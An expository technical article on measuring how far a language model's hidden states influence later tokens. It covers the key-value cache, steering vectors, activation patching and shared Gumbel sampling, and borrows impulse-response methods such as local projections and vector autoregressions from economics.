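# Measuring How Far Ahead a Language Model's Internal States Shape Its Later Outputs

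## How an earlier internal state can reach later text

A large language model continues a piece of text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it carries out billions of arithmetic operations. The intermediate results are vectors (ordered lists of numbers), one for every token at every stage of the processing. The model keeps much of this material in memory as it writes, so a vector from the tenth token can still affect the fiftieth. The size and reach of that effect bear on whether the model ever works out in advance where a sentence is going.

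### Tokens, layers and the cache

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives equations for what a transformer computes, summarized roughly below.

The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. It replaces each input token with a vector from a lookup table, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector for every token position. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state.

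Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. To update position t, it compares the query at t with the keys at t and every earlier position, but never with those at later positions. It then turns the match scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. In "Marie put the kettle on because she", a strong match between the query at "she" and the key at "Marie" would bring information about Marie into the hidden state at "she".

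Because of this, the keys and values at a position never change once the model has computed them. Software therefore stores them in a key-value cache, and the model reads from it at each new position.

After the last layer, the model converts the latest position's final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The software samples one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds it back in as the next input. During training, the next input is instead the token that actually follows in a real document, regardless of what the model would have written. This practice is called teacher forcing, and it is also useful in experiments.

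### Two routes forward

Suppose an experimenter alters the hidden state at position t while the model is writing. The effect on the very next token is direct, since the altered state feeds the layers above it and those layers set the probabilities. For anything later there are two routes, which Krishnamurthy's notation makes easy to see. Write Sₜ for the contents of the cache once the model has processed position t, and xₜ₊₁ for the token it writes next. Then

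Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, xₜ₊₁),

where T is the fixed computation that the trained network performs. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next. The alteration can travel in S, as changed keys and values that later positions attend to, or in x, as a different written word that later positions read.

The same equations give two extreme cases. A change to the final layer's output can reach later text only by changing the written token, because the cache holds keys and values computed from the input to each layer and so never includes that output. A change in the middle of a prompt can reach later text only through the cache, because the user has already typed the next word. Most experiments fall between these cases, and the two routes interact. A changed cache changes the choice of one word, and that word then affects everything after it.

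The written route alone can strongly affect later text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" or "Billy woke up in a spaceship", where one word changes what follows. They took answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tried the plausible alternatives at each token, and sampled many continuations from each. On one trivia question, the continuations named the correct actress most often up to the thirty-fourth token, then abruptly shifted to a wrong one. Some of the "forking tokens" they found, where the choice of token sharply changes the outcome, were punctuation marks.

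It is harder to show what the stored states do, because once the first word differs, the changed text usually influences later output too. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, changed the cached keys and values once, after the model had read the prompt and before it wrote anything, and small models then produced more explicit step-by-step reasoning. The experiment does not show how much of the later reasoning still depended on the cache and how much on the model having started to write in that style. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, altered hidden states only at the last token of the prompt, and in some tests this still controlled how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. They say that their experiments do not separate the effect of the stored states from that of the written text.

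Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of the cached hidden states. They had a model write short passages about two zones with meaningless labels such as "Zone K7". While the model dealt with one of the zones, they added a vector associated with pleasant or unpleasant feelings to its hidden states. They then switched the vector off and asked which zone the model would continue in. With the original cache in place, the vector could affect the choice through both the wording and the cached states. Next they had the model process the identical transcript from the beginning with no vector added, so only the wording could affect the choice. The model still tended to favor a zone that had been given the pleasant vector and avoid one that had been given the unpleasant vector. They call this effect the text channel, and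 the additional effect seen with the original cache the hidden-state channel.

A stricter version of the experiment ruled out influence through the text. The model wrote every passage without intervention, and the researchers applied the vector only while building a cache from the finished text, so the words were the same in all conditions. Five of the seven models tested still chose according to the vector, while vectors in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. This shows that cached states can influence later choices, at least in those five models. The experiment is weaker evidence about distance, because the vector stayed on through six whole turns of conversation, and altering one state at one position might have a much smaller effect.

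Processing a finished text in this way is an experimental use of teacher forcing. The fixed-text response is the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs when both receive the same later tokens. The free-running response is the difference when each run writes its own continuation, and it includes both routes. Fixing the text also removes most of the noise that sampling would add, which is why *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in vectors instead of words, compares runs on a single fixed answer string.

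### Impulse response and horizon

An impulse response is the change that one disturbance at a single moment causes in an outcome at each later point. Suppose signal staff on a commuter line hold the 8:00 train for ten minutes. The 8:10 then runs nine minutes late, the 8:20 runs six minutes late, and by ten o'clock the trains are back on schedule. Those delays, each measured against what would have happened without the hold, are the impulse response. The effect doesn't have to fade smoothly. If the hold makes a driver miss the start of an evening shift, a train can run late at six o'clock after an afternoon of punctual trains.

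Researchers can change a hidden state in a language model and measure the effect on a later output. The horizon, h, is the number of token positions between the state and that output, so the next token is at h = 1. The measured outcome might be the probability of a particular word, or whether an answer follows a given format. In Zhu and Zhu's formatting tasks, the effect on the final answer's format cannot be seen until the model writes the answer, however early the hidden state was changed.

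The term comes from economics, where researchers trace effects such as that of a surprise rise in interest rates on prices over the following months. They have long disagreed over whether to estimate each horizon separately (local projections) or to iterate a one-step model (vector autoregressions). Unlike economists, who cannot rerun an economy without the rate rise, researchers can rerun a language model from the same prompt with the state left unchanged. This removes one large difficulty, but several others remain.

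### Information, influence and planning

Three claims about hidden states and later text are often confused. The first is that a state contains information about later text, the second is that it influences later text, and the third is that the model is planning, meaning that it represents a later output in advance and uses that representation to shape the tokens that lead to it. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) draws similar distinctions in studying future-directed representations and holds that evidence for one does not by itself establish the next.

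To test whether a hidden state contains information about later text, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from that state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies in which researchers tested whether a layer's activations revealed properties such as syntactic category or sentence length. Researchers can also train a probe to predict the token three positions ahead. If the probe succeeds on new text, the state contains usable information about that token, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

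A model's internal state can contain information that its output doesn't reflect. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final-layer state picked out the right answer 73.9 per cent of the time on trials where the model answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested directly whether such states affect the output, using a vision model that counts objects. A probe could read the count from certain final-layer states, yet swapping those states for others didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, swaps did change the answer even though probes recovered little, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a state has no effect.

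A model can carry such unused information because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that if training produces a feature because it helps at one position, the shared weights can also compute it at other positions, including those where it is irrelevant to the next token.

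An experimenter has to intervene on the model to test influence. Activation patching does this by replacing a hidden state in one run with the matching state from another. For example, the experimenter can run "The capital of France is", save the hidden state at the country name in layer ten, and then run "The capital of Italy is" with the saved state in place of its own. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that state influences the answer. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) scores such experiments by the difference between the two answers' logits and by how much of the original difference the patch restores.

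A steering vector is a direction that the experimenter adds to a model's hidden states to push the output toward some property. A common method is to average the hidden states on texts with the property, subtract the average for contrasting texts, and add a multiple of the result during a new run. Berg and Kaiser's pleasant-or-unpleasant vector was of this type, with some cleaning. Many applications add the vector at every token, but adding it once is more useful for measuring a response over distance. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) do this in *What's the Plan?*, adding the vector at a single token and letting the model write the rest without further intervention.

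A hidden state can influence later text without the model having planned that text. Suppose a story begins with Billy waking up, and a hidden state changes the sampled location from "hotel" to "spaceship". Two paragraphs later, Billy opens an airlock. The state influenced the word "airlock" a hundred or more tokens later, but the model need not have represented an airlock when it sampled "spaceship".

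The stored route allows the same thing. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, use "breadcrumbs" for features that a model computes for the present prediction and that happen to be useful at later positions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something of no present use because later positions will need it. Wu and colleagues trained models so that errors at later positions could not change the computation at earlier ones. This hurt the performance of small models only slightly, which favours breadcrumbs, but the effect grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Even pre-caching is not always planning in the sense used here. In one of their artificial tasks, the model stores the sine of each input number because a later sum may need it. The stored number prepares for that sum but does not represent a later output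 or influence anything written in between.

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two parts that experiments can look for. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later goal word at an early position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. For example, a model about to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. If a representation of "elephant" causes the model to write "an", both parts are present. Several experiments use rhymed verse because it has more words between the early position and the goal word.

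There is probably no single answer to how far ahead an earlier internal state matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on strings from a formal grammar, the computation done before the first output token related mostly to the next few tokens, whereas in models trained to find paths it remained comparatively informative about tokens further on. These results measure information. Studying influence would require measuring how the response to a disturbance at one position changes with distance, and deciding what pattern of responses, at the goal word and at the words before it, would count as planning.

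## Defining the response to be measured

Two researchers who disturb the same hidden state in the same model can report different effects ten tokens later and both be right. Their results may differ because one let the model generate the text that followed while the other supplied it, or because one counted rhymes while the other compared vectors. A researcher therefore has to define the estimand, the exact quantity to be measured, before choosing a method.

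### A difference between two forecasts

Economists commonly define an impulse response as the difference between two forecasts, one with a shock and one without. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer (2025), in *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models*, use this definition for nonlinear models of the US economy, and it carries over to hidden states with little change. Let s be the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, δ the vector that an experimenter adds to it, and H the history, meaning every token up to and including position t. If Yₜ₊ₕ is the outcome h positions later, the response is

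R(h, δ) = E[Yₜ₊ₕ | s + δ, H] − E[Yₜ₊ₕ | s, H],

where E is the average over the model's random token draws. The vector δ has a direction as well as a length. In activation patching, it is the donor run's state minus the original state. The layer matters too, because changing the vector that leaves layer 20 alters the cached keys and values at that position only in the layers above.

The formula does not yet specify what happens between t and t + h. In the free-running version, each run draws its own tokens. In the fixed-text version, the experimenter supplies the tokens in between, c, and the response becomes

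F(h, δ, c) = E[Yₜ₊ₕ | s + δ, H, c] − E[Yₜ₊ₕ | s, H, c].

If the outcome is a probability or a hidden state, no randomness remains, and one pass through the model for each run is enough to compute the response. At h = 1 there are no tokens in between, so the two versions give the same result.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) uses the fixed-text version to measure how long a model retains traces of its prompt. Two runs start from different prompts and continue with the same human-written passage. The result can change depending on whether the shared text c comes from an encyclopedia, the undisturbed model or the disturbed model, so the source of the text is part of the estimand.

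### The word "sea"

Suppose a nudge to one hidden state raises the chance that the next word is "sea" by 0.30. Writing "sea" then raises the chance of a nautical word, such as "harbor" or "tide", at each later position by 0.5. The hidden states carry no other effect of the nudge forward. The measured outcome is whether the word at horizon 10 is nautical.

When each run writes its own text, the response is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. The fixed-text response is zero because both runs read the same first word, whether or not it is "sea", and the stored states have no additional effect.

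The free-running response is also 0.15 at horizons 5 and 50. A researcher who saw only this constant response could easily mistake it for evidence of lasting memory in the hidden states, although the hidden states' own contribution ended after one token. The fixed-text result alone would wrongly suggest that the nudge has no effect on the tenth word.

Subtracting the fixed-text response from the free-running response gives the share due to the written words only if the two routes don't interact. Suppose the nudge lifts the chance of "sea" from 0.10 to 0.40, and the altered state now raises the chance of a nautical word from 0.5 to 0.6, but only in texts that contain "sea". The overall chance of a nautical word is 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the disturbed run and 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 in the undisturbed run, so the free-running response is 0.19. The fixed-text response averages 0.04 over texts from the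 disturbed model and 0.01 over texts from the undisturbed one. The written route therefore accounts for either 0.15 or 0.18 of the 0.19, depending on which texts the researcher holds fixed.

Berg and Kaiser's two experiments correspond to these two choices. The model wrote the text under steering in the first and without steering in the second. The hidden-state effects were similar in the two experiments, which suggests that the interaction was small in that setting.

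A fixed-text response can also be large enough to change an answer. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies how a model picks a number when several would do. The researchers edited one internal value just before the answer and then removed the edit. The model wrote "1" as the first digit either way, but the finished answer was 17 with the edit and 15 without it. Since the first digit was the same, the difference must have reached the second digit through the cache. Swapping cached entries at the preceding position, which the edit had not touched, had no effect.

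### Choosing the outcome

The outcome Y still has to be chosen. Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen (1993), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Structures*, allow it to be any fixed function of the later values of a series, and track its expected value over time with and without a shock. For language models, the usual choices are log-probabilities, divergences, hidden-state distances and event rates, which can give different results.

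The log-probability shift is the change in the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one token. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compute it for every token of a response. They write two prompts that differ in only one passage, such as a rule or a piece of evidence, attach the same response to both, and subtract the log-probabilities the model gives to each response token. Each token follows the same response tokens in both versions, so each difference is a fixed-text response at one distance. The differences add up to the change in the log-probability of the whole response. An experimenter can use the same method to compare a text's log-probabilities with and without an altered hidden state, and does not need to generate any text.

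Logarithms give unlikely words a lot of weight. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 is a shift of 0.69, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is a shift of only 0.02. The measure also doesn't capture changes among words other than the one in the text. If the text has "boat" at some position and the disturbance moves probability from "ship" to "car", the shift there is zero.

A divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so moving 0.30 of probability from other words to "sea" gives 0.30. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the disturbed probabilities and q for the undisturbed ones, it is

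KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is the average log-probability shift for tokens drawn from the disturbed model. If the tokens come from the undisturbed model, the average shift is −KL(q‖p), and this can never be positive. A researcher who scores the undisturbed model's own text will therefore find that almost any disturbance makes it less likely on average, whatever the disturbance was for.

The distance between hidden states is useful for following an effect layer by layer, as Xiang does, but it is a weaker guide to what the model will write. Suppose a word's score depends only on the first coordinate of a two-number state. Adding (1, 0) to the state changes the score, but adding (0, 3) does not, even though it moves the state three times as far. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, prove a general version of this point and test it on Qwen3-32B.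 They used questions that the model answered correctly in their original wording but wrongly when reworded. For the wrong answers, they added a vector to the output of one attention layer. A vector pointing from the reworded version toward the original repaired 16 of 37 failures, while random vectors of the same size repaired none in 148 attempts.

The rate of a chosen event, such as a rhyme, is the easiest outcome to interpret and often the most directly relevant to a claim about planning. But it can miss small effects. On another prompt in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, the same components still influenced the output, but every continuation the researchers tested came out as 17. When the text is fixed, the event rate can't differ between runs because both contain the same words. The experimenter can instead add up the probabilities the model gives to all the rhyming words at the position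 where the rhyme would occur.

### When averages cancel

R is an average over token draws for one history. Most studies go on to average over many histories, and effects can disappear at this step. Suppose a disturbance raises the chance of a nautical word by 0.2 in half of the histories and lowers it by 0.2 in the rest. The average response is zero, but the average squared response is 0.04, whose square root is 0.2. In general,

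E[R²] = (E[R])² + Var(R),

with the averages now taken over histories. Neither term on the right can be negative, so opposite effects cannot cancel.

Hu and colleagues seem to have encountered such cancellation across questions. They added a cue to the prompt that favored a particular answer, held the model's written reasoning fixed, and intervened on the hidden states where the model predicts its answer. The intervention failed their preset test, which required a positive average effect. Yet a calculation from local slopes gave the correct sign of the effect for 73 of 82 questions. They ran this second analysis after seeing the first result, so it is only suggestive. Chen and colleagues point out that effects can also cancel within a single response, when positive and negative contributions at different tokens offset each other in the total.

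Squaring discards the direction of the effect and makes noise look like a response, since an effect of zero measured with noise still has a positive square. Xiang deals with both problems by computing two versions. One averages the hidden-state difference over several continuations and then squares it, which keeps only the part that all the continuations share. The other squares before averaging, so it also keeps differences whose direction varies from text to text. Comparing the two shows how much an effect fades because the differences shrink and how much because they stop sharing a direction.

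Squaring the average difference across eight continuations gives a value that is too large by one eighth of the variance between continuations. At long distances this excess can be much larger than the signal and make the influence seem to fade more slowly than it does. Xiang corrects for this by multiplying differences from separate continuations together instead of squaring their average.

### Size, sign and history

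The estimand would be much simpler in a linear system. Take a series in which each value is *a* times the previous one plus a random shock. Adding an extra shock δ to one value changes the value *h* steps later by *a*ʰδ, regardless of earlier values or later shocks. Gouriéroux and Lee (2025), in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models*, note that such responses are not random, are the same for every history, and are proportional to the shock. None of these properties holds in general for nonlinear systems.

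Language models are nonlinear even in the final step from logits to probabilities. If a disturbance adds 2 to the logit of "sea", the word's probability rises by 0.06 from a starting value of 0.01, by 0.38 from 0.50, and by less than 0.02 from 0.98. The response therefore depends on the history, which determines the starting probability. It is also not proportional to the size of the disturbance. Starting from 0.01, adding 4 instead of 2 raises the probability by 0.35, almost six times as much. Reversing the sign can change the size of the response too. Starting from 0.98, adding 2 to the logit raises the probability by less than 0.02, while subtracting 2 lowers it by 0.11.

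This distortion disappears if the outcome is measured as the word's log-odds, which change by exactly the amount of the push. Attention and sampling add nonlinearity that no rescaling of this kind removes. In sampling, a small change in a logit either changes the written word or has no effect on it.

Economists usually handle nonlinear systems with the generalized impulse response from *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models* (Koop, Pesaran and Potter, 1996). The main difficulty, as Potter (1998) explains in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, is that the effect of today's shock two steps ahead depends on the shock that arrives in between. The generalized response deals with this by averaging over later shocks. Potter rejects setting them all to zero, partly because the resulting path can be very sensitive to small errors in the model.

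Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It is convenient because nothing in it is random, but each run follows a single path that may be untypical. It can also miss a large change in probability. If nudging an internal state raises the probability of "sea" from 0.10 to 0.40 while another word stays at 0.50, greedy decoding picks the other word with or without the nudge, and the measured response is zero.

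*More Potent Monetary Policy?* (2007), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes how to compute a generalized response. The researcher picks a history from the data, draws a set of future shocks, and simulates the economy forward. The researcher then runs the simulation again with the same draws plus the shock of interest. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times, averages the differences between the paired simulations, and then averages over all the histories in one regime.

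For a language model, the histories are prompts or partial texts, and the future shocks are the random numbers used to sample tokens. The baseline is simpler than in economics, where Koop and colleagues' baseline forecast uses only the history and so averages over today's possible shocks. In a language model, the tokens up to position t completely determine the hidden state there, so the unaltered run can serve as the baseline.

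The last step, averaging over histories, might hide an effect that exists in only some of them. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer compute a separate response for every date in their data, which would allow a comparison of recessions with expansions. Someone studying verse could likewise average states at the ends of lines separately from states in the middle, since an effect might exist only at line ends. It also seems sensible to try δ, 2δ and −δ before describing any result as the effect of a direction, because the response to one of these changes is weak evidence of the response to the others.

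### Sharing random draws

Two free-running samples usually differ even when δ is zero, because the software draws different random numbers for each. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes much of this noise. In economics, *Bandwidth-Free Inference for Recursive Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions* (Vianna, 2026) also uses the same later draws for the shocked and unshocked paths.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use a known sampling trick to do this for text. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This produces each token with exactly the probability the model gives it, and all the randomness is in the drawn numbers, or noise, which the experimenter can save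 and reuse. Ravfogel and colleagues also show how to draw noise that could have produced an existing text, so an experimenter can ask how that text would have turned out under an intervention. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recorded noise after changing the model's input to produce alternative versions of student writing.

The gain comes from a standard identity for two outcomes A and B:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

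With separate draws the covariance is zero. With shared draws it is usually positive, because the same random draws tend to move both runs in the same direction. In the "sea" example, if the nudge raises only that word's logit and takes its probability from 0.10 to 0.40, every draw that gave "sea" before still gives it. The difference between the runs is then 1 in 30 per cent of pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.21, compared with 0.33 for separate draws. For a smaller nudge, from 0.10 to 0.12, the variance is 0.196 with separate draws and 0.020 with shared draws, so shared draws give the same precision with a tenth of the samples.

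Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how many samples are saved by sharing random draws when comparing different models on multiple-choice questions. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters needed 40 per cent fewer samples to reach the same error. The saving was up to 75 per cent for very similar models and essentially zero for very different ones. It should be near the top of this range for a disturbed model and its undisturbed copy, at least at first. *Cord* (2026) notes that shared and independent draws are equivalent under greedy decoding, because there is no randomness to share.

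Sharing draws does not change the average of A − B, so the estimand R stays the same, but it does change statistics about pairs. In the first example, the two runs disagree about "sea" in 30 per cent of pairs with shared draws and 42 per cent with separate draws, although the nudge is identical. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that sharing draws can also change how models rank by head-to-head wins. The proportion of continuations that changed and the squared difference between sampled pairs are therefore poor measures of a response unless the researcher also reports how the runs were paired.

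The saving also shrinks as the texts separate. Once their words differ, the model computes different logits for each text, and the same noise can pick unrelated tokens. If one text has an extra word, the same noise may produce a verb in one and a comma in the other. Ravfogel and colleagues edited an older model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome, then used the same noise to regenerate sentences that had placed it in Paris. In one pair, the texts match up to the name of the city, then the original describes the museum and the new version describes the sights of Rome. They attribute such drift to small differences in token choice that accumulate quickly. The edit stayed in place throughout their experiments, so it may also have added to the drift directly.

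*Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives a way to estimate how soon a split might come. If the two next-token distributions have a total variation distance of D, shared Gumbel noise picks the same token from both with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). If D is 0.01 for every token, that minimum is about 98 per cent per token, but the chance of getting through fifty tokens without a split could be as low as 37 per cent. No way of sharing randomness could raise the fifty-token chance above about 61 per cent.

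This drift is part of the free-running response, so sharing draws cannot isolate what the cache carries. At long horizons, most of the remaining saving comes from pairs whose texts, and therefore sampled events, are still identical.

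## Tracing influence directly at each distance or by iterating a one-step model

There are two ways to measure how much a disturbance changes the twentieth token after it. One is to compare the twentieth token in runs with and without the disturbance, then repeat the comparison for every other distance. The other is to learn how each step depends on the steps before it and apply that rule twenty times. Economists use a local projection for the first and a vector autoregression, or VAR, for the second. Given unlimited data and enough past steps in the VAR, the two methods give the same answer. Most of the one-step rules that researchers have fitted to hidden states so far use very few past steps, and with so few, the two answers can differ by a factor of ten or more.

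### The two formulas

The VAR is the older method. Macroeconomists in the 1970s relied on large models, some with hundreds of equations, built on assumptions that many of their colleagues found arbitrary. In 1980 Christopher Sims proposed a simpler approach, in which every series depends on the recent past of all the series. If wₜ is the vector of all the series at time t, then

wₜ = c + A₁wₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚwₜ₋ₚ + uₜ.

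Here p is the lag length, c and the matrices A hold the coefficients, and uₜ is whatever the past fails to predict. To get an impulse response, the researcher puts a disturbance into uₜ and runs the equation forward. Writing Cₕ for the matrix of responses at horizon h, and starting from C₀ = I (the identity matrix), the rule is

Cₕ = A₁Cₕ₋₁ + A₂Cₕ₋₂ + … ,

with at most p terms, and none reaching back before C₀. With a single lag this is just Aʰ. The same few matrices therefore determine the response at every horizon, although the researcher chose them only to predict well one step ahead.

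Jordà (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, objected to exactly this. A VAR can be the wrong model and still forecast the next quarter tolerably, but an impulse response depends on forecasts further and further out, where the errors compound. He proposed running a separate regression for each horizon instead. In a slightly simplified form it is

yₜ₊ₕ = μₕ + βₕxₜ + d₁·wₜ₋₁ + … + dₚ·wₜ₋ₚ + error,

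where x is the variable that receives the disturbance, y is the outcome, and βₕ is the response. All the coefficients are estimated afresh for each h, so nothing ties the response at horizon 20 to the response at horizon 19. The regression is also easy to extend. Jordà added squares and cubes of the regressors, which allows a large shock to have more or less than a proportional effect.

### Why they share an estimand

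Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021) proved in *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses* that the two methods estimate the same quantity when the number of lags is unlimited. For some years before that, the usual view was that VARs were more precise and local projections were more robust to a wrong model.

The argument is short. Take the part of xₜ that the control variables cannot predict, and call it x̃ₜ. By a standard property of least squares, the local projection coefficient is

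βₕ = Cov(yₜ₊ₕ, x̃ₜ) / Var(x̃ₜ).

The VAR traces the effect of the same x̃ₜ by iterating its equations. With unlimited lags, it reproduces every autocovariance in the data, meaning every covariance between one series now and the same or another series some steps earlier, so its iterated forecasts match the best direct linear forecasts. Because an impulse response is the difference between two forecasts, the direct and iterated responses can then differ only by a scale factor that is the same at every horizon.

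The proof requires stationary data, meaning that averages and autocovariances stay the same over time, but it doesn't require the economy to be linear. In a nonlinear system, both methods recover the same best linear approximation to the true responses. Plagborg-Møller and Wolf warn that this approximation may be very different from the true responses.

A VAR with p lags matches the autocovariances up to lag p and extrapolates the rest. If p is 2, for example, it matches the covariance between y and the value of x two steps earlier, but generally not three steps earlier. A local projection at horizon h uses the actual autocovariances up to lag p + h. The two methods therefore agree closely up to about horizon p, provided that distant lags do little to predict x, and can differ at longer horizons. If x is an unpredictable shock that the researcher observes, they agree exactly up to horizon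 p.

Plagborg-Møller and Wolf illustrate this with a standard model of the economy, assuming unlimited data. A four-lag VAR matches the true response of output to a surprise in government spending exactly through horizon 4, then diverges from it. The local projection, which uses the observed surprise, is correct at every horizon regardless of its lag length. *Local Projections or VARs?* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for monetary policy with 2, 6 and 12 lags, and the VAR and local projection curves again stay close up to the lag length.

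Montiel Olea and colleagues re-estimated four well-known applications, on monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology, and found that the two methods' estimates often differed by much more than the VAR's standard error.

### A worked example

Consider a single series,

yₜ = 0.9yₜ₋₁ + eₜ − 0.5eₜ₋₁,

where the shocks e are random and unrelated to one another. A shock of 1 raises y by 1 immediately. One step later, 0.9 of that carries over and the last term takes away 0.5, which leaves 0.40. From then on the effect shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the response at horizon h is 0.4 × 0.9ʰ⁻¹, or 0.19 at horizon 8.

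Suppose a researcher has only the series y and fits an autoregression with one lag. Its coefficient is the correlation between neighboring values, which is 0.63. The implied response is 0.63 at horizon 1 and 0.63⁸, or 0.02, at horizon 8. This response starts too high and then fades far too quickly, because a single coefficient is used to describe both the sudden partial reversal and the slow decay that follows.

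If the researcher also observes e, regressing yₜ₊₈ directly on eₜ solves the problem. yₜ₊₈ equals 0.19 times eₜ plus the effects of other shocks, which are unrelated to eₜ, so the slope is 0.19 on average. The table gives the values each method would approach with unlimited data.

| Method | Horizon 1 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True response to e | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Later y regressed on e | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
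| One-lag autoregression in y | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Four-lag autoregression in y | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Later y regressed on current y alone | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Using four lags removes most of the error. With unlimited lags, the coefficients would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, each half the previous one. Iterating them would reproduce the true path, which starts at 0.40 and then falls to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.36.

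The last row shows that a direct regression can also give the wrong estimate. Today's y still includes the fading effects of many earlier shocks, so its relation to y eight steps later is stronger than the effect of today's shock alone. A local projection needs to include the shock itself as a regressor, or enough controls to isolate it.

Iterating a one-lag VAR fitted to y and e together is exact at every horizon, because the current values of y and e contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The one-lag model of y alone fails because it omits e, not because it is iterated.

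### Translating the regressions to a language model

In a language model, the shock is the change an experimenter injects into a hidden state, and the outcomes are the later outputs. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each run and adds a vector δ to the state at position t if it comes up heads. Let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The slope in a regression of the outcome at horizon h on x is then the average outcome in the runs with δ minus the average in the runs without it. This works for both free-running and fixed-text responses.

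The coin flip is unrelated to anything earlier in the text, so the regression needs no lags. Controls such as the identity of the prompt only reduce noise. Running each prompt both with and without δ measures the same thing. In this sense, many intervention experiments on language models are already local projections of the simplest kind, if they record the outcome separately at each distance. If an experimenter varied the size and sign of the injection, they could add squared and cubed terms, as Jordà did, to see whether the response is proportional to the injection.

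The counterpart of a VAR is a one-step map fitted to recorded hidden states. If sₜ is the state at position t in some layer, the researcher estimates

sₜ₊₁ = c + Asₜ + error

and then reads the response at horizon h as g·Aʰ⁻¹δ, where g is a vector that converts a state into the outcome, such as the score of one word. The power is h − 1 because the state at position t itself produces the next token, at horizon 1.

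Economists accept this kind of extrapolation because they have only one short history to work with. Language-model researchers have less reason to, because one pair of passes over a fixed text gives the outcome at every later position, and each free-running sample covers all the horizons up to its end. Iterating a fitted map therefore saves almost no computation. Its main remaining advantage is that its estimates have lower variance at long horizons.

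### One position's state is not the whole state

A one-step rule can be exact only if its state contains everything from the past that affects the future. In a transformer, that state is the cache, which the exact rule Sₜ₊₁ = T(Sₜ, xₜ₊₁) updates at each token. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) defines the state the same way. Errors arise when a researcher replaces the cache with a single position's state and T with a fitted matrix.

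*Chaos in reason* (2026) uses a dynamical system that evolves a whole window of hidden states, dropping the oldest and adding a new one at each step, but its analysis follows only the newest token's state. Following that one state may be enough to describe a trajectory, but it is risky for predicting a response, because attention lets a later position read from an earlier one without passing anything through the positions in between.

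A short-memory model can miss a delayed effect entirely. Suppose yₜ = eₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₂₀, which resembles a language model that stores a name and doesn't use it until it writes the name twenty tokens later. Values of y that are 1 to 19 steps apart are uncorrelated, so an autoregression with fewer than twenty lags has coefficients of zero and predicts no response at any distance. A regression on the observed e finds the 0.5 coefficient at horizon 20.

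In a transformer, each layer takes input only from the layer below, so if the text is fixed, changing layer 20's output state at position t does not affect the layer-20 states at later positions. But a regression of each layer-20 state on the previous one will usually find a strong relation, because neighboring states reflect the same sentence and topic. The fitted matrix A can therefore be large even though the fixed-text effect it appears to describe is zero.

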